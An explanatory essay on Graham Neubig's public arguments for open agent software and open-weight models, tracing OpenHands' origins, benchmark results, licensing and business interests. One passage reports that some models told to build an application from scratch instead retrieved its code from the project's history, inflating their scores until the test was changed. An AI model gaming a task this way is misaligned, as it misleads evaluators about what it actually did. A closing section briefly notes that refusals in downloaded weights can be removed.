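# Graham Neubig's public views on open-source and open-weight AI models

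## Who is Graham Neubig, and what can be open about an AI system?

Graham Neubig is a computer scientist and associate professor in the Language Technologies Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. He is also chief scientist of OpenHands, a company he co-founded in 2024 that builds an open-source AI agent for writing software. (The company was first called All Hands AI, and the agent OpenDevin.) His earlier research dealt with languages that speech and translation software handled poorly. Aupperlee (2021), in the university profile *Neubig Named Finalist for Blavatnik National Awards for Young Scientists*, reported that he aimed to make the technology behind voice assistants work for everyone, not only for speakers of English and a few other languages. Much of his work since then has been on models that write code and agents that carry out tasks on the web. In the press release *All Hands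 Announces $5M to Scale AI Agent for Software Development* (2024), his co-founder Robert Brennan credits him and his collaborators with some of the first open-source language models for code. According to Schmidt Sciences' profile *Graham Neubig*, he publishes his papers, course materials, lectures and software openly, and has a joint project on simulating the safety risks of agents. In *One Year of OpenHands* (2025), he called himself an "open source advocate".

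AI developers disagree about how much of their systems to publish. Some let anyone download a model, while others keep the model on their own servers and sell access to it. Neubig favors openness, but much of what he has said publicly is about the software that turns a model into a working agent, rather than the model itself. The two are easy to confuse because people call both "open source".

### Open-weight, open-source and closed models

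In practice, a language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn one piece of text into another. Training sets the weights. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model.

The developer of a closed model keeps the model file, and customers send text to the developer's servers and get text back, often through an API, a connection that lets one program call another. Anyone can download, run and modify the file of an open-weight model.

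An open-source model, in the strict sense, comes with more than its weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, set out the requirements for AI in version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. People must be free to use the system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. To make this possible, the developer must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer may withhold data it cannot share, but must still describe where the data came from and how it selected, labelled and filtered them.

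For ordinary software, publishing the source code is enough, because the code is what a programmer edits. A model's weights are a poor substitute for source code. A user can fine-tune a downloaded model, which means training it a little further on new examples, but cannot find out from the weights what the developer put in, or rebuild the model with something left out.

Few well-known models meet the standard. A presentation published by the OSPO Alliance (2025) lists OLMo and Pythia among the examples of open-source AI, and lists Llama and Mixtral, two of the best-known downloadable model families, as non-compliant. James Landay, a director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, says of models released only as weights, "That's not an open model. That's open distribution" (Stanford HAI, *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough*, 2026).

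Neubig himself uses the term "open source" more loosely. In his anniversary post he called Qwen, the model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, an "open-source large language model", whereas Stanford HAI classes Alibaba's recent Qwen3.8-Max as open-weight. Many people in the field use the term as he does, but readers have to tell from context what he means when he praises open source.

### From model to agent

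A model by itself only produces text. Fixing a bug also requires something to open the files, run the program and report what happened. Brennan described doing this by hand on the podcast Practical AI in April 2025. He would ask ChatGPT or Claude for some code, paste it into his editor, run it, copy the error message back into the chat, and repeat. His first agent was a small program he eventually wrote to do the copying for him.

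*OpenHands* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), a paper on which Neubig is the last author, gives a more exact description. An agent takes in the current state of its surroundings, including its own earlier actions and their results, and produces the next action. In OpenHands that action might be a shell command, a piece of Python code or a step in a web browser. The software runs it inside a sandbox (an isolated environment that keeps mistakes from spreading to the rest of the machine) and adds the result to a log. The model then receives the log and produces another action, and this repeats until the task is done or the agent stops without finishing it.

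The agent framework is the software around the model. It holds the model's instructions and tools, the log, and the code that runs commands. Some frameworks work with only one developer's models, but OpenHands is model-agnostic, meaning that users can choose open or closed models from different developers.

So there are at least four separate choices about openness in a coding agent:

- whether the developer releases the model's weights
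- whether it also releases the training code and information about the data
- whether the agent framework is open
- who hosts the system, that is, on whose machines the framework and the model run

Hosting belongs on the list, though it is not a matter of licences, because it largely determines who sees the user's data. Running the system on one's own machines is called self-hosting. Each of these choices can be made separately. A company can publish its framework but depend on somebody else's closed model, or publish a model's weights without describing the training data. Neubig distinguished between frameworks and models on Practical AI, where he predicted that open source would keep up with closed competitors in agent frameworks but added "not necessarily the underlying foundation models".

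### One bug, three set-ups

Suppose a payroll company's private code has a bug that makes employees pay tax twice if they change jobs in the middle of a month. An engineer gives an agent a two-line description of the problem. The agent searches the code for the tax function, opens the file, edits a few lines and runs the tests. Two tests fail, so it reads the error messages and edits again. After perhaps thirty rounds of this, it proposes a change for the engineer to review.

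The engineer might see much the same thing on the screen whichever system did the work. What differs is who has control over it.

| | Closed product | Open framework, closed model | Open framework, self-hosted open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can inspect it? | The vendor | Anyone can read the framework; only the model's developer can examine the weights | Anyone can read the framework and examine the weights, though often not the training data |
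| Who can change it? | The vendor | The user can rewrite the framework but does not hold the model | The user can rewrite the framework and fine-tune the model |
| Who sees the payroll code? | The vendor, and any outside supplier of its model | The model's provider sees whatever the framework sends it | Only the payroll company, if it keeps everything on its own machines |
| Who can withdraw it? | The vendor | The model's provider can cut off the model; the framework stays | Nobody can recall the copies already downloaded |

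If the agent in a closed product keeps missing the relevant file, the engineer can do little except rephrase the request or complain to the vendor. The cause might be a bad search tool, an instruction that cuts long files short, or a weakness in the model, but the engineer can't tell which from outside. The vendor may also replace any of these parts from one day to the next.

With an open framework, the engineer can read the source code. If the software is cutting files off after a certain number of lines, she can change the limit that afternoon and offer the fix to everyone else. But she cannot inspect the closed model that the framework calls, or keep all her code on her own machines. The model can only work on text it receives, so every file the agent opens and every error message it gets back goes to the provider's servers. Those files may be a small part of the code base, but they are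 likely to include the most important code.

Who hosts the framework also affects who can see a user's code. Brennan told Practical AI that OpenHands' own cloud service sent everything through the company's servers and through Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and that this put off some security-conscious customers. Such companies often started with the free version, which was much the same framework, running it on their own machines with whichever model they had already approved.

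Closed models can be withdrawn. In 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models fully offline under an export-control order, according to Stanford HAI. A company using an open framework could respond to a withdrawal by switching models. OpenHands can call models from more than 100 providers, according to *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2026). But switching can have drawbacks. Neubig said on the podcast in April 2025 that Claude was good at editing files and at not repeating failed steps, while many other models got stuck in loops. The ranking of models has changed since, but a team that has built its work around one model will usually notice when it has to use another. Neubig also granted that a company relying entirely on closed models can never fully achieve the openness it believes in.

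If the payroll company hosts an open-weight model itself, it doesn't need an outside provider. It can fine-tune the model on its own code, disconnect the machine from the internet, and keep using the same version for ten years. This permanence is also a risk, because a developer who discovers a dangerous flaw after release cannot recall the copies.

Some open-weight models also need far more memory than an office computer has. Kimi K3, one of the strongest of mid-2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters by Stanford HAI's count, and these alone would fill 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. A small firm would have to choose a smaller model or pay another company to run Kimi K3. If it pays, that company's servers receive the payroll code and the firm must again trust an outsider, although it can change hosts and keep the same model.

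The firm that runs everything itself can test the model as much as it wants and measure what goes on inside it. But if the developer has kept the training data private, even this firm cannot check whether the model learned its tax rules from an out-of-date manual.

### How OpenHands began

On 12 March 2024 the start-up Cognition announced a coding agent called Devin. *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024) included demonstrations of the agent building websites, fixing bugs and taking paid jobs from the freelancing site Upwork. Wu reported that Devin resolved 13.86% of the problems in a random quarter of SWE-bench, a test made from real bug reports and feature requests in open-source projects. The previous best was 1.96%. Devin's score was startling at the time, though it looks small now. Devin was also closed. Engineers who wanted to use it had to join a waitlist, and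 Cognition had not yet published the technical report.

An open imitation started the same day, according to the date Neubig gives. Junyang Lin and Binyuan Hui, two members of the Qwen team, created the OpenDevin repository on the code-sharing site GitHub. At first it held only a README, the text file that introduces a project. When the company's three future founders told their story to Hevesi (2024), in *OpenHands: From README to open source movement*, Brennan remembered the README as a single paragraph promising to build Devin, but open source.

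Neubig, who was already doing research in the area, found the project through Twitter. He was struck by how many GitHub users had starred an empty repository. Lin and Hui wanted to begin with an architecture diagram and a plan. Neubig suggested using Claude that night to make an interface that looked like Devin and putting it online so that people would have something to work on, and Lin and Hui agreed.

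The front end was a mock-up with no real agent behind it, and Neubig told Hevesi that probably anybody could have made one. He thought the speed mattered most. He had been in a couple of start-ups, and in his experience researchers tend to want to do such a thing in two weeks, while start-up people want to do it today. Brennan, who saw the mock-up and then sent in one of the first code contributions, agreed that having something visible helped. He also pointed out that Cognition's video of its closed product had shown all the volunteers what to aim for.

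In the terms of the payroll example, OpenDevin started out as an open framework calling a closed model. Neubig used a closed model to make the first interface, and the set-up instructions in an early copy of the repository include entering a key for OpenAI's service.

Xingyao Wang, then a doctoral student at the University of Illinois, had planned to build something like Devin in the fifth year of his PhD. Cognition did so first, and after a bad night Wang joined the project. Neubig says it would never have succeeded without him.

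Investors got in touch within a week or two of the project taking off. Brennan then spoke separately with the main early contributors to see who wanted to start a company. Lin, Hui and Bowen Li preferred to stay in their jobs at Alibaba and a Chinese research lab. Wang took some convincing because he was halfway through his degree. Brennan said Neubig "was in 100%".

Neubig announced the company on 15 July 2024 in *Introducing All Hands AI*. He wrote that everyone should be able to use such a powerful technology and help improve it, and that a volunteer community could not do that work without full-time staff and computing power. He has had a financial interest in the success of open agent software since that day, and his main published arguments for it all date from then or later. But he had long been releasing his academic work openly, so it would be unfair to conclude that his opinions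 came from the company.

The July post still used the name OpenDevin. By 5 September, when Brennan announced $5 million of seed funding led by the venture firm Menlo, the project had become OpenHands, and the company later took the same name. The company raised a further $18.8 million in 2025. By August 2026 it reported more than 9 million downloads and 500 contributors, according to the page for Brennan's talk *Sandboxes Aren't Optional*.

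## What reasons does Neubig give for openness, and how strong are they?

Neubig gave his reasons for openness on three known occasions: a joint interview with his co-founders in October 2024, a conference talk that December, and the Practical AI podcast in April 2025. He mostly argued for open agent frameworks. His case for open models is shorter, and most of it came later.

### Building one agent instead of fifty

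Neubig's first reason for openness in the October interview was that it avoids wasted effort. He told Hevesi that progress on agents might happen "in a cloistered way within 50 companies 50 times", with some of the results slightly better than others, or an open-source community could build one agent that everyone uses. He thought the community approach would also produce the best software.

The argument only works if the fifty companies want much the same thing, and for the core of a coding agent they probably do. In the December talk, which Latent Space's *2024 in Agents* (2024) reproduces, Neubig said that OpenHands gave its agent only five or six tools, for running programs, editing files and browsing the web. For everything else the agent writes code, using the same libraries as human programmers. Fifty companies seem unlikely to each need their own version of that. Their needs differ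 more in what they add to this core. Neubig said that an agent for auditing insurance would need a different interface from one for coding, and by April 2025 large customers were asking OpenHands to adapt to their own code or programming language. A shared base with private additions seems more realistic than one product for everybody.

It is less clear that the companies would do their share of the work. A firm that improves its own copy of an open framework can usually keep the improvement to itself. It has some reason to send back a bug fix, because otherwise it must reapply the fix to every new version, but little reason to send back something that wins it customers. OpenHands' own figures from August 2026 come to one contributor for every 18,000 downloads. (Downloads overstate the number of users, since one user can download the software many times.)

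Academics have contributed more visibly. The OpenHands paper by Wang and colleagues lists 24 authors from seven universities and three companies. Contextual AI is the only outside company, since the other two are OpenHands itself and Alibaba, where the project's two founders worked. By April 2025, academic partners had also added 20 benchmarks to the project's testing software. Neubig said on Practical AI that researchers usually agree to do this because they want people to use their work. Competing companies don't have the same incentive.

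There is also a case for letting fifty companies try fifty designs, because if the whole industry had agreed on one in the spring of 2024, it might well have picked the wrong one. OpenHands started as a framework for many specialised agents, such as a debugger, a software architect and a web browser, which could hand tasks to one another. Neubig told Practical AI that this turned out to be surprisingly ineffective for software engineering. A single agent with all the relevant information could do most tasks and was easier to maintain.

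Neubig could reply that the project found its mistake and changed course, and that anyone who disagrees with an open project can copy the code and develop it differently. This is true, but each copy brings back some of the duplication. In December he also recommended several ideas that other research groups had developed separately and OpenHands was not using, including agents that explore several solutions and back out of the bad ones.

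In any case, several teams built coding agents. Latent Space's introduction to the talk lists Devin, Cursor, Windsurf, Bolt, Lovable and v0 among that year's products. In September 2026 International Business Times' *4 Open Source Alternatives to Devin* (2026) recommended four different open ones. Even people who dislike duplication can disagree about what counts as a duplicate. When an audience member asked Neubig about the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's proposed standard for connecting models to outside services, he said it was not a bad idea but seemed "kind of duplicated", because GitHub already had an interface that agents could use.

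Coding agents may weaken the argument. Neubig said in April 2025 that the OpenHands agent had made 209 commits (recorded changes) to the project's code in three months, while the next most active contributor had made 142. If agents do much of the building, building fifty separate versions takes less effort than it used to. The agent was also fixing the easy bugs that newcomers would normally use to learn the code, and Neubig said the team was still working out what to do about that.

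### Research access

Neubig's argument about research was modest at first: in October 2024 he said that an open project gives academics tools for the research they already want to do. By April 2025 he used it to predict that open frameworks, though not necessarily open models, would keep up with closed ones. He argued that academics love working on agents and would do it together if they had a good shared code base.

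Evidence from the time partly supports him. At the end of 2024, OpenHands ranked first on the full version of SWE-bench with 29%. On the smaller SWE-bench Verified it scored 53%, behind Amazon Q, devlo and OpenAI's o3, which had 71.7%. But these scores measure a framework and a model together. Neubig's team also ran several models inside the OpenHands framework, so the differences in those results came from the models. Claude did much better than the others, GPT-4o was acceptable, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was the best of the downloadable models.

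Neubig also expected that as models got better at following instructions, developers would need to do less engineering around them. If he is right, open frameworks may well keep up with closed ones, but that will matter less because more of an agent's ability will come from the model. A community can then match a company's framework and still have a worse agent, which seems to be the main weakness in the parity argument.

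Nathan Lambert, who studies and writes about open models, says in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that the "obvious answer" is that they won't keep pace with closed labs in every area. But open models may not need to match closed ones to be useful for research. Turing Post, introducing an interview with Lambert, describes open models as the main place where experimentation still happens, and says this matters even when they trail the best closed ones.

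How much a researcher can learn depends on which parts are open. If the model is closed, she can measure the effect of a change to the framework but cannot find out why the model behaves as it does. Neubig faced this limit when he tried to explain why Claude avoids getting stuck in loops. He concluded that Anthropic must have somehow trained it to try a different approach when stuck, which is a reasonable guess but one he could not check.

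Researchers could not answer every question with the weights alone either. Neubig estimated in December 2024 that the agent solved 30 to 40% of the problems in his own projects without help, compared with 53 to 55% on SWE-bench Verified. He thought the most likely reason for the gap was that the models had already seen the benchmark's projects, and sometimes the same bug reports, during training. To measure that effect, a researcher would need to know what was in the training data. Some developers release part of this data. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, gives the example of Nvidia's Nemotron models, which come with much but not all of their training data.

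In the October interview, Wang also favors openness for the sake of research, but his reason is that he wants to know whether results are true, whereas Neubig wants more people to be able to work on agents. Wang is skeptical of impressive results when nobody else can get the code, and he values outsiders who run his code and find his mistakes. His standard is more demanding than Neubig's, because even if a team publishes all the code for its framework, nobody can rerun an experiment that used a closed model the provider has since changed or withdrawn.

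### Transparency and control for companies

Neubig said in October 2024 that some companies want an agent they can run locally, with "transparency and control", but do not want to build one from scratch. He did not elaborate, but an example from the December talk shows what control can mean. When npm, a tool for installing JavaScript packages, hits an error, it sometimes asks the user a question and waits. The OpenHands agent did not answer and timed out about two minutes later. Neubig wrote a short set of instructions that the framework adds whenever the agent uses npm, telling it how to avoid the interactive prompt. He did not need access to the model to do this. A bank could do the same for an unusual internal tool.

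Transparency is also a real benefit, though it covers the agent's actions better than its reasons. An engineer can read the instructions the framework sends, the commands the model generates and the results that come back. A closed product might also display a log of the agent's actions, but its customers can't check that the log is complete, as users of an open framework can.

The engineer can't learn from either kind of log why the model chose to delete one file and keep another. She can ask the model, but its explanation is more text from the same model. There can also be too much information to read. OpenHands showed users a plain-English summary of each step and let them click to see the full command, and Neubig described auditing very good but imperfect agents as a big challenge. So an open framework with a closed model inside gives a company good control over what the agent may do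 and a reasonably good record of what it did.

### Access and power

Neubig ended the December talk with a call to action, for which he gave moral reasons. He said that powerful AI tools should not be opaque or restricted to a certain set of people. They should be affordable and should not increase differences in power between people. Ideally, they would help people do well what they could not do before. These reasons fit his earlier work on languages neglected in speech software, so he is unlikely to have come up with them for the company's benefit.

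He called open source "one way to do that" and said there were others, such as making things cheap or subsidising them. His example was the language-learning company Duolingo. He said it charges Americans $20 a month, so it can teach English to people in South America for free, which helps them find work.

Duolingo's free users get their lessons, but the company owns the product, decides what it teaches and could start charging at any time. If Neubig counts this as a success, he is mainly concerned with unequal access among users, and a closed AI lab with a generous free service could satisfy much of that concern. Someone worried about a few labs becoming too powerful would see the example differently, because a free service that everyone depends on makes its owner more powerful.

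Brennan made the argument about concentration in the October interview, saying that the technology was "too powerful to be held in a closed source way by a single entity". He also likes to own and control the software he uses. Neubig was in the same conversation and may well agree, but he did not say this.

He came closer in April 2025, when he said on Practical AI that agents might drastically change software development, and that either other people would make this change "for us" or developers would do it "ourselves together". He called this the ideological reason for open source. The argument is about who gets to decide, so no subsidy can answer it. But he made it on behalf of software developers, and agents will affect other people too. An open framework also gives developers a say over only the framework. If it runs on a closed model, the lab that owns the model still sets the price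 and decides how the model behaves.

Users of a free agent framework still have to pay for the model, which an agent may call hundreds of times for one task. Open weights do more to make agents affordable, because any hosting company can offer the same model, and competition between hosts should push the price down towards the cost of running it. This is probably the best link between openness and low prices, although Neubig did not state it explicitly. In December he predicted that competition among all model developers, including closed ones, would bring prices down.

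The value of open source code also depends on who can use it. Neubig asked in the talk how a lawyer or a chemist could come to use coding agents as naturally as programmers do. A lawyer may well get more from a cheap closed product with a good interface than from a free repository. Openness helps her indirectly if somebody else uses the code to build her something.

### Who would pay for open models?

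Neubig ended his call to action by asking the audience to train strong open-source models, especially cheap ones for coding agents. He was probably using "open-source" loosely, as he usually does. In April 2025 he gave practical reasons for wanting such models. The best closed models were expensive, and a cheaper model could handle the easier parts of a task. A company also needs a model it can fine-tune if it wants to adapt an agent to a customer's code. These are good reasons for a business to want open-weight models to exist, but they don't explain why anyone would pay to train them.

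In a July 2026 essay, *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Yoav Artzi, a professor at Cornell who also works for Google DeepMind, points out that volunteers can sustain open-source software because they mostly give their time, whereas training a model also requires a great deal of hardware and energy. This complicates extending the fifty-companies argument from frameworks to models. Sharing models could save more, because fifty separate training runs waste far more than fifty separate frameworks, but volunteers cannot provide the necessary hardware and energy by donating their time.

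Artzi suspects that others are currently covering the cost. Chinese labs release many of the strongest open models, and he thinks state industrial policy is probably behind them, though he stresses that this is partly speculation. If some of these labs train on the outputs of closed models, closed developers are paying part of the cost too. In neither case has a community come together to build something once. Neubig did not address funding in his December 2024 appeal.

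Artzi's positive case for openness also differs from Neubig's. He hopes that a variety of models will guard against a single way of thinking and reduce the concentration of power, and that models running on people's own devices will protect their privacy and autonomy. His wish for many models is compatible with Neubig's wish for one agent that everybody shares, as long as that agent can run on any model, as OpenHands can.

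Artzi writes that academics cheer for open models because these are "a lifeline for academic research (including mine!)", and he treats this as a reason to be wary of what academics say. Neubig is also an academic, and his company makes an open framework. He too has talked about how keen academics are on open agents, but as a reason to expect open frameworks to do well. His personal interest does not make his arguments wrong, and anyone can check whether fifty companies are duplicating work. It is a better reason for caution about his forecast that open frameworks will never really fall behind, which is much harder to check and very convenient for his company.

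### Have his reasons changed?

Neubig has added to his reasons more than he has changed them. He repeated his October 2024 complaint about duplication in April 2025, when he spoke of everyone inventing the wheel together instead of reinventing it. His argument that developers should shape the change themselves was new, as were his points about the cost and customisation of models. He did not repeat the December point about differences in power, though he still hoped to make software creation accessible to anyone who wants it. Some of this may reflect his audiences, which were first the readers of a company blog, then a room of AI researchers, then podcast listeners interested in putting AI to practical use.

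He had also expressed caution about open models earlier, placing them a little behind closed ones in December 2024. He has continued to speak publicly about agents, for instance in *Lessons from the Trenches in Building Agents for Software Development*, an invited talk at a machine-learning workshop in December 2025, but the April 2025 podcast is his latest known statement of why they should be open.

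## Does OpenHands practise what he argues for?

The OpenHands framework is about as open as Neubig says agent software should be, but the company has got its best results by running closed models in it. Its own work on open-weight models, though useful, seems to have stopped in 2025. The company also sells some of its software to large customers under stricter terms.

### What outsiders can study and replace

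The OpenHands paper by Wang and colleagues describes the agent's working loop in detail. In the payroll example, one round would go like this:

1. The framework turns the engineer's request and the log of everything done so far into a list of messages, and sends it to the model.
2. The model replies with text. The framework works out whether the reply is a shell command, some Python code, a browser action, a message for the engineer or a signal that the job is finished.
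3. If it is a command, say one that runs the tax tests, the framework passes it to a small server inside the sandbox. The sandbox is a Docker container, which behaves like a separate computer with its own shell, Python session and web browser. The agent can reach the folder of payroll code that the engineer chose to share.
4. The server runs the command and returns the output, which the paper calls an observation. The framework adds it to the log and starts the next round.

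Outsiders can change nearly all of this. The core of an agent is one function that takes in the log and returns the next action, and Wang and colleagues print a minimal version that fits on half a page. A new tool is an ordinary Python function. A team can also supply its own container, for instance one with the old database that its payroll system needs, and the framework will install its own server in it. If the model is closed, the only part outsiders can't change is the model's choice of command in the second step.

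The log is also useful to people outside the company. *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Agent Frameworks on Code-centric Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), an independent comparison, describes it as a complete record of each task. OpenHands publishes the logs from its own benchmark runs and credits a team at Carnegie Mellon with analysing them. In April 2026 Neubig gave an example of what such logs can reveal. Some models that were supposed to build an application from scratch had instead retrieved the code from the project's history. After his team changed the test, several models' scores fell by 10 to 30 percentage points. This is probably the best evidence that he practises the transparency he recommends, since the discovery made his own leaderboard look worse.

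### The dependence on closed models

In the paper's main results, every OpenHands agent ran on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. On a set of 300 SWE-bench problems, the same agent solved about 7% with GPT-4o-mini, 22% with GPT-4o and 26% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Neubig made the same choice in the December 2024 talk that Latent Space reproduces, using Claude to run the agent in three live demonstrations. He asked the agent to plot benchmark scores, write a script to send emails and add a pie chart to a monitoring tool. Claude had done best in his team's tests, though he warned that those tests were already a few months old.

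The company admitted the problem the following spring, when Wang told users of open-source agents in *Introducing OpenHands LM 32B* that "you are still reliant on API calls to an external service". He offered the company's own 32-billion-parameter model as the solution. To build it, the team had an existing agent attempt tasks in open-source projects, then fine-tuned a coding model from Alibaba's Qwen family on the successful attempts. Wang does not name the model that powered the agent, but if it was closed, the new open model got some of its skill from a closed developer's work.

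OpenHands LM solved 37.2% of SWE-bench Verified, close to the 38.8% of a DeepSeek model with about twenty times as many parameters, and it could run on a single consumer graphics card. Featherless AI, in *OpenHands/openhands-lm-32b-v0.1* (2025), lists its licence as MIT, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model. Wang called it a research preview. It sometimes repeated steps, and he expected it to do worse on work other than fixing GitHub issues. OpenHands also released the smaller 7-billion-parameter version he had promised, but no later version is known.

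Neubig was more directly involved in the next attempt. In *Devstral*, on 20 May 2025, Wang and Neubig announced a model that the company had built with the French developer Mistral AI and trained to work with OpenHands. It scored 46.8% on SWE-bench Verified, more than six points above the previous best open model, and could run on one consumer graphics card or a Mac with 32 GB of memory. In *Mistral launches Devstral Small 24B, a new open-source LLM for coding*, The Decoder reported that it replaced a Mistral model that was not available for commercial use. Devstral's Apache 2.0 licence allows this.

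Wang and Neubig also compared prices. Mistral charged $0.10 per million tokens of input for Devstral (a token is a short piece of text) and $0.30 per million tokens of output. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost 30 times as much for input and 50 times as much for output. If an agent reads a million tokens during a task and writes 20,000, the task costs about 11 cents with Devstral and $3.30 with Claude. The saving is smaller if Devstral needs several attempts, but it could make about 30 of the same length for the price of one with Claude.

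Mistral then continued with other partners. In December 2025, Mistral's *Introducing: Devstral 2 and Mistral Vibe CLI* presented two successors. Devstral 2 has 123 billion parameters, scored 72.2% on the same test and needs at least four data-centre graphics cards. Devstral Small 2 has 24 billion parameters, scored 68.0% and still runs on consumer hardware. Mistral had human evaluators compare Devstral 2 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they clearly preferred Claude.

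The announcement does not mention OpenHands. It names two other open agents, Cline and Kilo Code, as partners, and introduces a third, Mistral's own Vibe. So less than seven months after helping OpenHands get a good open-weight model, Mistral had its own competing open-source agent, the sort of duplication Neubig had complained about.

### How far behind are open-weight models now?

Neubig's 2024 ranking is out of date, but he has helped produce a newer one. In early 2026 OpenHands launched the OpenHands Index, a leaderboard of how well models perform inside the OpenHands framework on five kinds of work: fixing bugs, building applications from scratch, improving the interfaces of websites and apps, writing tests and looking up information. The company chose these after studying what customers of its cloud service used agents for.

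A snapshot of 2 June 2026 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, has Claude Opus 4.8 first with an average of 71.9, followed among OpenAI's models by GPT-5.5 with 65.9. The best open-weight models were GLM-5.1 with 58.2 and Kimi K2.6 with 57.1, both Chinese and both just ahead of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. GLM-5.1 came out in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 had come out the previous November and scored higher, so the open model was about four and a half months behind on its release. (This is approximate, because OpenHands updated its framework between tests.)

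In April 2026 Neubig wrote that several open-weight models were within a few percentage points of the leading commercial ones and were now good enough for production, not only for experiments. The June figures support his estimate of the gap if "leading" includes Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. But GLM-5.1 was more than eight points behind Claude Opus 4.6, which had been available since February. *The OpenHands Index*, which Michelini and Neubig wrote three months after the launch, is more accurate in calling Claude "consistently a few months ahead of the trend". It also notes that GLM-5.1 came near the top in front-end work, where open models had struggled, while Claude and GPT were well ahead on long building jobs.

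The June snapshot predates the strongest open-weight models of late 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) extends the comparison to 3 December. He takes an open-weight model's score on a general index and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached it. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score among open-weight models, 337, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368. An earlier Claude model had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka adds that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the gap to the best existing model could be larger.

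His figures also suggest that the time gap has not closed much since Neubig's talk. Llama 3.1 405B, the best open model in his tests, was 71 days behind when it came out, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. Of the major releases in between, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95. Epoch AI, a research group, uses a different index and puts the average since January 2026 at four months.

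How much a few months matter depends on the job. Ruby on Rails (2026), a project that makes a popular tool for building websites, published a coding test in September 2026 in which Kimi K3 scored 90% and the two best Claude models scored 92%. Each model had 63 runs, so the difference is about one run. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) concludes that both open and closed models can handle tasks of under eight hours, and that open models reach tasks of 8 to 12 hours about four months after closed ones. Either kind could easily handle the payroll bug.

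The absolute improvement is also large. OpenHands scored 53% on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2024. A year later, Devstral Small 2 scored 68.0% and could run on the payroll company's own desktop computer. Some of that improvement may come from models having seen the problems in training, as Neubig suspected of earlier scores, but probably not all of it.

In 2024, someone who wanted a good OpenHands agent more or less had to use a closed model. Now they have more of a choice, though closed models are still better at the longest jobs. Closed models were also generally faster when OpenHands launched its Index, but the company ran the open ones on standard hardware and thought this might partly explain the difference.

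### What is free and what is for sale

According to its README, the project is under the MIT licence except for one folder, called "enterprise". OpenHands describes this folder as "source-available", meaning that anyone can read the code but must buy a licence to run it for more than a month. That restriction means the folder is not open source in the usual sense. The company has since split its software into several repositories and tells users to check the licence of each one. It also sells a cloud service for people who do not want to run the software themselves.

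According to OpenHands, the enterprise product adds roles for different users, single sign-on, budgets and connections to services such as Jira and Azure DevOps. These are mostly tools for managing many people. A small payroll company can do without them and use the agent for free, while a bank with 3,000 engineers will probably pay, and it can read the code before it buys. For someone who wants powerful tools to be available to more than a few, charging for these features is better than charging for the agent itself.

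### Agent Canvas and the hope for one agent

In 2026 OpenHands replaced its old browser interface with Agent Canvas, an open-source program for starting and supervising coding agents. On its product page, *Agent Canvas*, OpenHands invites users to "bring your own agent". Canvas can run the OpenHands agent as well as Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI build mainly for their own models. OpenHands says it can also run Gemini and any other agent that supports ACP, a common protocol for controlling agents. Several agents can work at once, each on its own copy of the code. In *Introducing Agent Canvas*, Greene emphasises automations that connect agents to services such as Slack and GitHub, so developers don't have to prompt each agent by hand.

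This is hard to reconcile with Neubig's hope in October 2024 that a community would build one agent for everyone. If that had happened, nobody would need a control centre for half a dozen agents. When the payroll engineer runs Claude Code through Canvas, Anthropic supplies both the agent and the model, and OpenHands supplies only the interface and the scheduling.

The complaint about duplication may still apply to control centres, the layer above agents. Fifty companies don't need fifty of either, and they may find it easier to agree on a control centre because each can keep the agent it likes. A shared control centre could also make it easier to leave a vendor, since a team that has built its automations in Canvas should be able to replace Claude Code with the OpenHands agent and keep much of the rest. Neubig is not known to have said publicly what Canvas means for his earlier hope. Canvas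 looks more like an adjustment to a market with many agents than a change of principle, but that is a guess.

### The company's interest in cheap models

OpenHands sells a model-agnostic agent, so it gains when good models are cheap and plentiful. Its customers pay for the model as well as the agent, so a cheaper model leaves them with more money and more reason to use the agent. OpenHands also depends on Anthropic and OpenAI while competing with their coding agents. A strong open-weight model gives it some protection if either company raises prices or favours its own product.

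Privacy is another selling point. When Wang and Neubig announced Devstral, they recommended it to companies with strict security requirements and invited those wanting private deployments or more customisation to get in touch. Brennan, the chief executive, also promotes the company as a way to avoid lock-in. Techstrong TV's *The Open Source Agent Revolution* (2026) introduces an interview with him by contrasting OpenHands with corporations that try to tie developers to closed systems.

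So Neubig has a business reason to ask for cheap, open coding models, whatever his other reasons. That doesn't make the request a bad one, since the payroll company wants a model it can afford, modify and keep on its own machines, and it is no worse off because OpenHands wants the same. OpenHands also mainly needs many interchangeable models. Several closed developers competing hard on price would give it much of what it needs, so self-interest does not fully explain a preference for open weights.

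This interest is a reason to read the Index more carefully. OpenHands designed it, runs it on its own framework and benefits if readers conclude that they should be free to switch between models, although Techstrong TV calls it independent. But the company publishes the test code and results, so a sceptical competitor can rerun the tests. Claude also took first place at the launch, in the three-month update and in the June snapshot, even though its developer sells a rival agent.

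## How far do his views answer concerns about misuse?

Neubig hardly addresses misuse in his arguments for openness, and he appears to have made no public statement about regulating or banning open models. Many other people have, especially since open-weight models became good at hacking in 2026. Their arguments help show where his case needs more support, but they aren't evidence of what he thinks.

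### Why critics want limits

A company that runs a closed model can deal with a criminal customer by training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring what people ask for, closing accounts and, as a last resort, withdrawing the model. Once a company has published the weights, it can rely only on the refusals, and anyone who downloads the model can remove them.

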